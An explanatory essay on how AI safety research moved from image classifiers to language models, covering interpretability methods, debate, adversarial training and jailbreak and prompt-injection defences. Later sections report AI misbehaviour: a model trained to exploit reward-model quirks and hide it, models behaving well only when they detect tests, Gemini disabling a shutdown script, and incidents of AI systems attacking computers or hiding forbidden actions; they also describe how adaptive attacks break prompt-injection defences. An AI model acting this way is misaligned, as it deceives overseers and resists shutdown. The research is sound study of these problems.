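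Huang and colleagues found a significant drop in performance for every task and training algorithm they tried, even when the changes would not have interfered with a person's view of the screen. They tested attackers with and without access to the network's weights. Goodfellow, who had helped devise the one-step attack, co-wrote the study, so it directly extended classifier research. The attack requires only a network that maps pixels to scores, so researchers could study reinforcement-learning agents without using the idea that the agent maximizes utility.

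Debate used an image classifier in a different role. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to get safe advice from highly capable AI systems. Two systems argue for opposing answers, and a person who could not have worked out the answer alone decides who won. The paper supports the idea with an analogy from complexity theory. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge whose time is polynomial in the length of the question could correctly answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. PSPACE is thought to include problems far too hard for such a judge to solve alone.

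Irving and colleagues ran the experiment on MNIST's handwritten digits and replaced the human judge with a classifier that could see only six pixels. Both debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong digit, which it had to choose in advance. They revealed pixels one at a time and couldn't lie about a pixel's value, but the dishonest debater could pick misleading ones. The debater whose digit the judge scored higher won, regardless of how the other eight digits scored.

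Suppose the image shows a 7 and the dishonest player argues for a 1. That player reveals pixels from the long downstroke, which both digits have. The honest player only needs to reveal a bright pixel at the far left of the top bar, where a 1 would normally be blank. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six pixels chosen in debate, so debate removed almost three-quarters of the judge's errors.

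Random pixels are an easy baseline to beat, and a helpful player working alone would presumably do at least as well as two opponents. The advantage of debate is that the judge does not have to know which player is honest. In this experiment the classifier represented a person with limited understanding, and the dishonest debater was in effect an attacker looking for inputs that would fool it. The experiment used a classifier to address a worry about strong optimizers, so it supports the third premise least of all.

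Kovařík used debate to train an image classifier in 2019, as *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) recounts, but later experiments mostly used text, with mixed results. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes a 2022 study by Parrish and colleagues in which debate did not help judges answer questions about stories, and a 2023 experiment on the same questions in which it did. The 2023 debates were longer, and the judges could question the debaters but could not read the story at all. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano had also found a weakness that could not appear in a debate over six pixels. A dishonest debater can build an argument so long and complicated that the honest one has no short way to show where it goes wrong.

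In 2020, interpretability researchers also moved from classifiers to agents. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Jacob Hilton and colleagues, including Olah and Cammarata, studied an agent that plays CoinRun, a platform game with newly generated levels. The agent's network outputs probabilities for its next move and an estimate of future reward. The researchers adapted the methods of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* to show which objects on the screen raised or lowered that estimate. They found features for coins, enemies and saws, traced some of the agent's failures to objects it had misperceived, and edited the weights to make it blind to chosen hazards. This was about as close as the two lines of work came to each other, since a method designed for labels helped people see what an agent treated as good or bad for it.

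Hilton and colleagues also found that agents trained on a larger, more varied set of levels developed more interpretable features. This could explain why Olah had seen few meaningful features in agents trained on Atari games, where the scenes vary little. If so, ImageNet classifiers were easier to interpret because their training data was more varied, not because they lacked goals.

Stuart Armstrong's 2020 post "If I were a well-intentioned AI... I: Image classifier", also on the AI Alignment Forum list, took the opposite approach. Armstrong wrote from the point of view of an AI that means well but lacks information about what people want, and considered how it would deal with problems such as adversarial examples and unfamiliar images. Classifiers have no intentions, but the post shows how easily someone used to thinking about agents could describe a classifier as one, which is a small piece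 of evidence for the weak version.

### The networks that were available

A simpler explanation for the interest in classifiers is that they were among the best neural networks of the time and were easy to study. Trained copies and labelled photographs were easy to get, and many experiments ran on a few graphics processors. Researchers who wanted to study a real network would probably have started with classifiers whatever they believed about the future of AI.

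Christiano gave reasons of this kind in Arbital's *Unsupervised learning and AI control*, written when supervised learning still dominated the field. He recommended that safety researchers work with systems trained on external feedback rather than unsupervised learning, in which a network learns from data without such feedback. He argued that people understood existing techniques better than unknown future ones and could experiment on them, and that the results would be especially useful if controlling AI became urgent surprisingly soon. He advised thinking more about unsupervised learning as it matured, and stressed that this was advice about research methods, not a prediction about where machine learning would go.

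Christiano used "reinforcement learning" for any system that optimizes an objective set by feedback, whether it predicts image labels or plays a game, so his terms don't separate classifiers from agents. His example was a network trained on human labels to recognize scenes with people in them. He expected better versions to come closer to the labels a person would give, including the mistakes, and warned against assuming that a future network would instead learn which scenes "really" contained people. He analysed the classifier by asking what behaviour would best satisfy its training objective, as one would with an agent. A researcher could therefore work on classifiers for practical reasons and still think about AI mainly in terms of optimization.

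If people studied classifiers because those were the networks available, then the utility-maximizer framing did not alone decide which networks they studied, and the strong version of the claim still fails. But convenience also makes the classifier work weaker evidence that the safety community had several competing pictures of the danger. It weakens the evidence for the utility-maximizer claim too. By the mid-2010s reinforcement learning had produced impressive game players, so safety researchers had a practical reason to study agents, and their experiments on agents don't prove that they had utility functions in mind.

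If the available technology mainly determines which systems safety researchers experiment on, they should move to whatever works best when the best networks change, but if the maximizer picture does, they should stay with agents that learn from reward. Many moved to language models, whose basic training consists of predicting text, and this favours availability as an explanation of experimental work. The evidence is only moderate, because companies also train language models by reinforcement learning and use them as agents, so someone worried about maximizers had reason to move as well.

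Availability explains the theoretical work less well. Nobody at MIRI had a superintelligent agent to experiment on, and easy access to photographs doesn't explain why researchers there spent years studying idealized agents. As the LessWrong reader suggested, they may have done so because they lacked better mathematics, just as experimenters studied image classifiers because they lacked other good networks.

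### Two subjects, neither of them language models

Studying image classifiers as well as game-playing agents broadened the field, but neither line of research centred on language models, which soon became the most important systems. Astral Codex Ten makes a similar point about the theorists, who listed several designs, none of which described language models well.

Blaming the utility-maximizer picture for this gap would be unfair, because for most of the period there was little to study. OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2, an early language model that wrote fairly fluent text, in February 2019, a month after Drexler's report. People with other pictures of AI did not foresee this development either. Drexler admitted in his later essay that the technology had developed in ways far from anything he had anticipated, although he thought his general model of AI services still fitted. Christiano's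 advice to wait for unsupervised learning to mature also led away from text prediction, for reasons unrelated to maximizers.

The second line of work therefore shows that researchers considered some variety of problems, such as silent failure and opaque reasoning, but gives little evidence that they expected many kinds of system. Like the first, it followed what deep learning could already do.

### How much of the weak version survives

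The best evidence for the weak version is the disagreement over what counted as safety research. Grietzer described a clash in which many mainstream researchers regarded steady progress on reliability as alignment work, while researchers at the core of the AI-risk community dismissed it as "safety-washed capabilities research". Hendrycks complained of the same dismissive attitude. A classifier that copes with fog or resists an attack seems more reliable. If the people who worried most about agents treated such work as beside the point, their picture of AI affected newcomers' choices, even though it didn't stop anyone from studying classifiers.

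On the other side, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* calls mechanistic interpretability, or reverse engineering neural networks, probably the most broadly respected direction in the field. Olah's team did much to create that direction with its work on InceptionV1. But the essay describes opinion after language models arrived, and a widely respected line of research may still have had few people working on it. Grietzer also saw signs of a newer approach that puts intelligible reasoning at the centre of AI safety, but thought in 2024 that it had not yet consolidated as the Berkeley view once had.

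The weak version of the claim is probably right about theory and arguments about strategy from 2015 to 2020, but it is doubtful for experiments, because the networks available at the time explain the choice of subject at least as well. Someone could test this by counting how many safety-funded proposals from those years would still make sense without the utility maximizer. Without such a count, critics who say the balance was skewed are relying mainly on their own impressions of the field.

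## What interpretability research carried over to language models

Chris Olah left OpenAI and in 2021 helped found the AI company Anthropic, where he turned from InceptionV1 to language models. His team there published its work in an online series, the Transformer Circuits Thread, whose name recalls the earlier Circuits thread in *Distill*. The team kept the terms "features", "circuits" and "superposition", and much of the earlier method. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had worked on the original circuits research, argued that superposition had been the wrong explanation for what the researchers saw in InceptionV1.

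Like an image classifier, a language model outputs a score for each item on a fixed list. The language model's items are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the scores become probabilities for the next token. Nearly all large language models are transformers. For each token in the text, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Attention layers copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. MLP layers contain ordinary neurons and process each token separately.

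### Five features in two dimensions

In 2020 superposition was a conjecture that rested mainly on the car circuit. Two years later, Nelson Elhage and colleagues turned it into a mathematical model in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Their network squeezes a list of features x into a shorter list h and then tries to recover the original:

h = Wx
x̂ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction the network assigns to one feature. Training minimizes Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

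With five features and two dimensions, only two features can have perpendicular directions. If the features are usually all present at once, the trained network stores the two most important and ignores the rest. If the features are rarer, it stores four, in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. If they are rarer still, it stores all five, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

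Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72° apart. A feature with an activation of 1 therefore also registers as cos 72° = 0.31 along each neighbouring direction, and as cos 144° = −0.81 along the two directions further away. A threshold can remove these false readings. Suppose every feature is either present (1) or absent (0), and the network computes

x̂ᵢ = max(0, 1.45 Σ cos(θᵢⱼ) xⱼ − 0.45), summing over all features j,

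where θᵢⱼ is the angle between directions i and j. If only one feature is present, its own output is 1.45 − 0.45 = 1. Its neighbours get 1.45 × 0.31 − 0.45 = 0, and the other two get negative totals, which become 0. The network recovers all five values.

It fails when features are present at the same time. If two features that aren't neighbours are both present, each gets 1.45 × (1 − 0.81) − 0.45, which is negative, so neither appears in the output. The absent feature between them gets an output of 0.45.

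Whether the pentagon is worthwhile depends on how often this happens. If each feature is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, the pentagon's total squared error averages about 0.0013, compared with about 0.030 for a network that stores two features perfectly and always guesses the average for the other three. If each feature is present half the time, the pentagon's error is larger, at 1.51 against 0.75 for the other network.

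Larger networks have room for many more features, because two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.03 in magnitude. Most of the things a language model can represent are also absent from any given sentence, so the conditions that favour superposition seem realistic. But the toy model shows only that training can produce superposition when features are rare and independent. It can't show that a particular real network uses superposition.

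### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer does store features in overlapping directions, researchers need a way to find those directions without a list of the features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations x as

x ≈ x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Each dᵢ is a learned direction, and fᵢ(x), which is never negative, gives the strength of that feature in x. The autoencoder usually has several times as many directions as the layer has neurons. If each direction has length 1, a standard loss is

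L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalizes the total activation, so that only a few features are active at a time.

In the earlier example, a car gives the three dog neurons the activations (1, 1, 1). An autoencoder could describe the car as a beagle plus a poodle plus a collie, at a penalty of 3λ. Or it could learn a separate car direction, (1, 1, 1)/√3, and describe it exactly with one activation of √3, at a penalty of 1.73λ. Training therefore favours a car feature, although no single neuron represents cars.

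In 2023 Anthropic's researchers applied the method to a transformer with one layer of 512 neurons and extracted thousands of features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. The median feature scored 12 on a 14-point scale for how well a person could explain it, while the median neuron scored 0. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with up to 34 million features. One feature was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. When the researchers fixed that feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

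The sparsity penalty can also hide features. Suppose a model represents "begins with S" and the word "short" along two perpendicular directions. Describing the word "short" with both features takes a total activation of 2, but a single feature halfway between them takes only √2, or about 1.41. The autoencoder can therefore lower its loss by adding the "begins with S" direction to the feature for "short". The general "begins with S" feature then doesn't activate on "short", although someone reading its label would expect it to activate on every word that begins with S. David Chanin and colleagues found this gap and others like it in *A is for Absorption* (2024).

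The penalty also makes activations too low. For a feature of true strength a, the value that minimizes (a − f)² + λf is a − λ/2, and any feature weaker than λ/2 is set to zero. Newer designs avoid this, for example by keeping only the largest few activations. Reconstruction is also imperfect. In the largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet, about 65% of the features were never active in a large sample of text. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that two autoencoders with different random starting weights shared only about 30% of their features in one language model, so the method doesn't reliably find the one true list of a network's features, if there is one.

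Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether an imperfect list of features could still be useful. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team expected detectors built from a few readable features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, concluded that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but simpler tools do better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. One such tool is a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that researchers fit to labelled examples. Another is a steering vector, a direction that they add to or subtract from the activations to change the model's behaviour.

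### Back to InceptionV1

Researchers also used sparse autoencoders to study InceptionV1, the network where the problem had first come up. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained them on five early layers, with between two and eight times as many features as neurons. The curve neurons found earlier had not covered every orientation. Gorton tested the autoencoder features on drawn curves, as the Circuits team had done with the neurons. Some features matched the known detectors, and others filled several of the gaps.

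InceptionV1 also has a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the feature that responded to both was a fault of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with a larger sparsity penalty. As the penalty rose, that feature's maximum activation fell and the maximum activations of the other two rose. Another neuron, which preferred boundaries with fur on one side, split into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur.

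Gorton presented these results as examples and did not systematically measure how common they are. A curve between two neurons' preferred orientations should activate both of them a little, so the new curve detectors may simply reflect an autoencoder with more features than the layer has neurons dividing a continuous range of angles more finely. The double-curve neuron is better evidence that one neuron can combine two separate features.

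Two years later, Cammarata returned to the same network and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He and Olah had found the car circuit in 2019, and it was the only example of its kind he ever saw. The original interpretation requires a later layer to read the combination of dog neurons as a car, but Cammarata says in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that nothing in the network does this. He also re-examined a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. His new explanation is that it detects a V shape found on both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in *MIT Technology Review*.

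Cammarata blamed the confusing neurons in InceptionV1's last layer on the network's design and on weak tools. He retrained the network with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and judged 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. The original team had found almost none that were. Smaller versions of the network had neurons for broader categories, such as all cars, while larger versions had neurons for particular kinds of car. Superposition should make the smaller networks mix unrelated things instead.

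Cammarata made a similar claim about language models. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could explain only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure. In a preliminary audit of the much newer Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of its neurons had one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He thinks most of the apparent mixtures arise because neurons extend what they detect in small steps during training. For example, one neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

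Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, offered more systematic evidence. They work at Goodfire, as does Cammarata, a coauthor. At each step, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model, and its average prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. Given one of these descriptions, a second model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron.

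That test was easy because it compared activating passages with random text, much as the InceptionV1 test compared photographs from the two extremes of activation. The experiment with weak activations partly addresses this concern, since it suggests that the model depends mostly on the strong activations that the descriptions cover. But a small average loss can hide large errors in rare situations, which matter most for safety. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledged that some neurons do respond to unrelated things.

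*Media Monitor* quotes sceptics including Chris Potts of Stanford, who called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, who led the 2020 study of the game-playing agent and now works at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Hilton's objection is compatible with readable neurons, because researchers could know what each neuron responds to and still not know what billions of weights compute together.

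Researchers probably gave up on neurons too early, but no stronger conclusion is justified yet. Superposition may still describe other parts of a transformer. For example, a model with a 100,000-token vocabulary and a 5,000-dimensional residual stream can't give every token a direction perpendicular to all the others, however interpretable its neurons are.

### Finding text that activates a neuron

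Feature visualization did not transfer to language models in its original form because it relies on making small changes to the input. An image is still an image after a pixel's brightness rises from 0.52 to 0.62. Text is made of discrete tokens, and there is no token a tenth of the way from "cat" to "dog". A language model does convert each token into a list of numbers that gradient ascent can change, but the changed list usually matches no token.

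A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens, which is too many to try. Researchers have therefore relied mainly on real passages that strongly activate a neuron or feature. This may be less of a limitation than it seems, since real photographs were more helpful than synthetic images in the Tübingen experiments.

Language models can now search for inputs that produce extreme activations, which is also the aim of feature visualization. When Tigges and colleagues gave a model a description of a neuron, it wrote text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a sample of ten billion tokens. The description serves as a hypothesis, which is probably wrong if the text fails to activate the neuron. Gradient ascent on an image starts without a hypothesis, and a person has to interpret the resulting picture.

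### Circuits in transformers

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) began with networks simple enough to understand from their weights, with at most two attention layers and no MLP neurons. Each attention layer contains several heads, and each head does two separate jobs. It computes a query for the current token and a key for each earlier one, and how well they match determines how much attention the earlier token gets. It also determines what information to copy from the tokens it attends to. For each job, researchers can multiply two weight matrices together and interpret the product, much as the Circuits team had combined two-step connections in InceptionV1.

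In the two-layer networks, the researchers found a circuit that continues repeated text. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later reaches "Ada" again. A head in the first layer has already marked the position of "Lovelace" as coming after "Ada". At the second "Ada", a head in the second layer, called an induction head, uses that mark to attend to "Lovelace" and raise its score as the next token. If "Lovelace" has an attention score of 4 and nine other positions score 0, the softmax gives "Lovelace" e⁴/(e⁴ + 9), or 86%, of the attention.

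*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) explored the hypothesis that induction heads are the main way language models learn from earlier parts of a text. These heads formed during a short phase of training in which the models suddenly got better at using earlier text. The evidence was causal for small networks made only of attention layers, but mostly correlational for large models. If the hypothesis holds, induction heads are a better example of universality than anything the Circuits team found in its first year, because the same small algorithm appears in models of very different sizes.

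Reading weights by hand was impractical for large models, so Anthropic's researchers developed attribution graphs, which trace how a model produced a particular output. They first train a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder. It predicts the output of the MLP layers from their input and expresses it as a few active features. For a given prompt, they hold the attention pattern fixed, so the effect of one feature on a later one is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a weight. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had similarly estimated how much a floppy-ear neuron contributes to the score for a dog breed.

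In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku with "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Those features, together with others for naming a capital, activated features that raised the score for "Austin". A weaker route led directly from Dallas to Austin. To check the graph, the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California taken from another prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". This experiment used the same logic as removing InceptionV1's neuron for right-facing heads, but it tested a more specific prediction about which wrong answer the model would give.

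Attribution graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the graph captured only part of the computation, and a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person hours to analyse. That is faster than the months spent on curve detectors, but each graph applies to only one prompt, whereas an account of the curve detectors applies to every photograph.

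Attention is one reason that graphs of a language model's circuits leave gaps in the explanation. In InceptionV1, the weight between two neurons is the same for every image. In a transformer, the text determines how strongly one position affects another. A graph that holds the attention pattern fixed can't explain why the model attended where it did.

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, broke attention queries and keys into features. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their two-choice questions. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. Harm features in the keys were interacting with a refusal feature in the query, which reduced the model's attention to the correct answer. Suppressing the refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

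Models that reason at length before answering are also hard to study with circuit methods, which usually explain a single pass through the network that produces one token. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens, picking each one partly at random and then reading it back as input. Google DeepMind pointed out that this random choice isn't differentiable, so researchers can't follow gradients through it. One alternative is to treat each sentence of the reasoning as a step in the computation and intervene on sentences, much as circuit researchers intervene on neurons. Researchers restart the model 100 times from just before a sentence and 100 times from just after it. If the share of correct answers rises from 40% to 70%, for example, the sentence mattered.

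### The auditing game from 2019 to 2025

Olah's team at OpenAI had practised finding flaws that a colleague had planted in an image classifier. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Samuel Marks and colleagues, describes a larger version of this exercise that Anthropic's researchers ran with a language model in 2025. The model's hidden objective was to exploit quirks in reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues invented the quirks, such as higher scores for recipes that contain chocolate, and wrote documents describing them. They trained the model on these documents, then trained it to exploit the quirks and to avoid revealing that it did so.

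Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the objective, using a mixture of sparse autoencoders, searches through the data and prompts designed to expose the behaviour. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find the objective.

The result supports the idea that inspectors with full access can find a dangerous objective before a model is deployed, which was Olah's most important reason for interpretability. It is weaker evidence that reading a model's activations is useful, because every successful team could also search the data in which the quirks were described. A real developer may have no document that describes what went wrong. The researchers had also planted the objective, and one that arose by accident in training might look different inside the model.

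*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaced the list of features in an autoencoder with ordinary text. The method trains one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another copy to reconstruct the activation from the description. AI agents with this tool did better than agents without it at finding what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

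Training rewards these descriptions only for helping with reconstruction, so a fluent description may be false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with other methods. When they used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not mention this.

### What interpretability teams aim for now

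By late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had stopped trying to reverse engineer whole networks. It now picks problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and turns each into a task with a measurable result. It tries the simplest methods first, including methods that don't examine the network's internals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* uses as its main example Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, apparently because it could tell they were tests.

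Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, explained the remedy. Researchers recorded the activations h for a prompt such as "you're in a test" and for one such as "you are talking to a real user", and used the difference as a steering vector:

v = h(test) − h(real user)

Subtracting the vector v from the model's activations made it less likely to treat the situation as a test, and misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better. The exact rate is uncertain because the subtraction only partly removed this tendency and may have had other effects. Still, it made the safety test work again, even though nobody understood the circuit behind the behaviour.

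In another case, DeepMind's researchers explained a model's behavior without looking inside it. Gemini sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, which looked like an attempt to protect itself. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish its task and to allow the shutdown. When they told it clearly that the shutdown took priority, it always complied.

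Some readers thought the team was giving up too much. One commenter argued that important discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that nobody could have planned the work of Newton or Darwin around its later uses. The team agreed that some researchers should keep working this way, but thought the field already had more than enough of them. Hendrycks instead complained in a comment that people in AI safety should have foreseen this outcome, and said he had deliberately left interpretability out of his 2021 agenda.

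Anthropic's team kept its ambitious programme for longer. In December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team too had moved away from trying to explain models fully, towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that people can learn less than before from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading the reasoning, which was enough in the Gemini case, may stop working. Lindsey wrote that this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

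Another reason was a series of incidents in which AI systems attacked real computers or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators needed to know what was happening inside the model when it acted, and what in the situation had influenced its decisions.

The Jacobian lens, one of the team's tools, is distantly related to the image gradient. It reads out the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. It averages Jacobians, which are tables of derivatives, over many positions in text to produce one table for each layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, described an improved version that groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups whose derivatives are too noisy. Like feature visualization, the lens works only after researchers remove noise from the gradient.

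### The people who moved

A few people connect the two periods. Olah took the questions about InceptionV1 to Anthropic, and Neel Nanda coauthored the 2021 paper on transformer circuits before he led DeepMind's team. In 2019, Evan Hubinger wrote up Olah's plan for auditing models, and he later coauthored the 2026 paper on natural language autoencoders. Olah also gave Gorton feedback on the search for missing curve detectors.

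Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers now reverse engineer neural networks, far more than the small team that studied InceptionV1. Most of them came later and learned their methods from that team's articles. They also took up the team's idea of superposition, which shaped years of work on sparse autoencoders before Cammarata disowned it.

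Cammarata's change of mind has attracted attention at OpenAI, where he did the original work. The company held talks in 2026 about buying Goodfire or partnering with it. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's research.

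## What robustness research carried over to language models

Language models, like image classifiers, can fail on inputs designed to make them fail. Several researchers who had tested defences for image classifiers, including Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, went on to test defences for language models. Their main rule, that a defence must survive attacks designed specifically for it, has proved just as necessary for text, but the defences themselves have been harder to transfer.

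### From a pixel budget to a "harmful" answer

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if it produces a wrong label without exceeding the perturbation budget. A program can check both conditions, and any two laboratories will get the same answer.

Researchers mostly study two kinds of attack on language models. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get the model to answer a request that the developer wants it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. A successful jailbreak produces a harmful answer instead of the wrong label an image classifier would give, and nobody has formally defined "harmful".

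Attacks on language models also have no limit on how much the input can change, for reasons Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explained in *Position*. The definition of an attack on an image classifier has to require that the altered picture stay close to the original, because replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog is not an interesting attack. Dangerous instructions from a language model are dangerous whatever question produced them, so any text can count as an attack. However, some apparent successes mean little, because a model that repeats harmful text supplied by the user has revealed nothing new.

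Researchers at first identified harmful answers by searching for set phrases, and now usually ask another language model to judge. Rando and colleagues pointed out that many of these judges count any answer except a refusal as harmful, even a useless one. A defence may also miss the same harmful answers as the judge. Suppose 100 attacks produce harmful answers, and the judge and the defence's filter both recognize the same 80. The filter blocks those 80 and the judge labels the other 20 harmless, so the defence gets a perfect score while letting 20 harmful answers through.

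Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, added that language models used as judges are often only slightly more accurate than guessing. They also criticized benchmarks that combine different kinds of harm in one score. Some benchmarks count copying copyrighted text as a security failure, although some developers never trained their models to avoid it. Schwinn and colleagues recommended measuring one kind of harm at a time, on models that other researchers can download. Companies often update their closed models without saying so, which makes experiments on them hard to repeat.

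Text is also discrete, so attackers can't follow a gradient in small steps as they can with pixels. Automated searches for attacks on language models are slow and unreliable, and skilled people still do better. This makes defences harder to test. With images, researchers can check a test by removing the limit on how much the attack may change the image. If the attack still fails, that is a sign that the test is faulty. Attacks on language models have no such limit to remove, and automated ones often fail anyway, so a failed attack may mean either that the defence is strong or that the attack was weak.

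Carlini made a similar point to an audience of alignment researchers in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He said he could find out in two days whether a defence for an image classifier worked, but didn't think anyone knew how to do this for a language model. He accepted that text might be the easier problem, because a text of perhaps a thousand words, each chosen from about 100,000 tokens, gives an attacker far fewer options than a million continuous pixel values. He worried that someone could solve the problem and nobody would be able to tell. Rando and colleagues, who include Carlini, warned that another decade of research might bring no meaningful progress.

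### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, made an early attempt to apply adversarial training to language models for safety by training a classifier to recognize descriptions of injury. Paul Christiano, who had listed adversarial training in 2018 as one way to prevent rare disasters, proposed the project. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) described its aim in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* as avoiding even a single catastrophic failure in use. As a harmless substitute for a catastrophe, they chose a sentence describing an injury to a character in a story.

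A language model took three sentences of fan fiction and generated a fourth. A classifier with 304 million parameters then estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced an injury. If the estimate was too high, the system discarded the sentence and generated another. Attackers could write any story, so the researchers had human labellers decide what counted as an injury.

The classifier went through three rounds of attack and retraining. In the first, contractors wrote examples that fooled it. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased those examples. In the third, contractors used a tool that suggested edits and highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score. It used gradients to find these words, much as Simonyan and colleagues had mapped the influential pixels in a photograph. The attacks supplied 18,910 of the final 166,210 training examples.

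The system could be very cautious because it could always generate another sentence. It rejected any sentence with an estimated probability of injury above about 0.18%, and so discarded roughly a quarter of the harmless ones. Human raters still preferred its output to unfiltered output 49.4% of the time, close to the 50% that would show no loss of quality.

Adversarial training doubled the average time that contractors needed to find a failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. It made no measurable difference on ordinary text. Among 100,033 ordinary examples, 2,447 contained an injury, and the classifier missed two of them before adversarial training and two after. At that rate, a system that screened 100 million such examples would miss about 2,000 injuries.

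The team later said that its first announcement had been too positive and that the project had fallen well short of its aim. After the paper came out, one of the researchers spent about 40 minutes using the tool to write a graphic description of an injury, and the classifier gave it only a 0.10% probability of describing one. The team thought the classifier might have learned to recognize the style of the attacks instead of becoming robust in general. The classifier was also too small to learn much from the attacks. With an ordinary cut-off of 50%, it classified more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted attacks as harmless.

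The researchers did not consider this a clear negative result either, because they could have run the project better. For example, they told contractors to push the score as low as possible, which produced mostly borderline injuries and few blatant ones, and they retrained the classifier too rarely. In Mądry and colleagues' method for images, a program makes new attacks for every batch of training data. Redwood needed a person to spend many minutes on each new attack, so it could not easily produce new attacks that often, which was the part of the method that had made it work.

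The team also came to think it had chosen the wrong kind of failure to study. A classifier may miss an injury because its reading comprehension is too weak. A larger model would then do better, but researchers would learn little about alignment from the improvement. The catastrophes that worried the team most, such as an AI system hacking the computers it runs on, take skill to cause, and a system can avoid them by not attempting them.

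### Twelve defences retested

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues broke most of the image defences they tested from one conference. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues did much the same to 12 language-model defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). The developers of most of these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but they had typically tested against fixed lists of old attacks or general-purpose searches that took no account of the defence. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and used plenty of computing power. For most of the defences, more than 90% of attacks succeeded.

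The contrast is clearest for four defences against prompt injection:

| Defence | How it works | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text and tells the model not to follow instructions in it | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |
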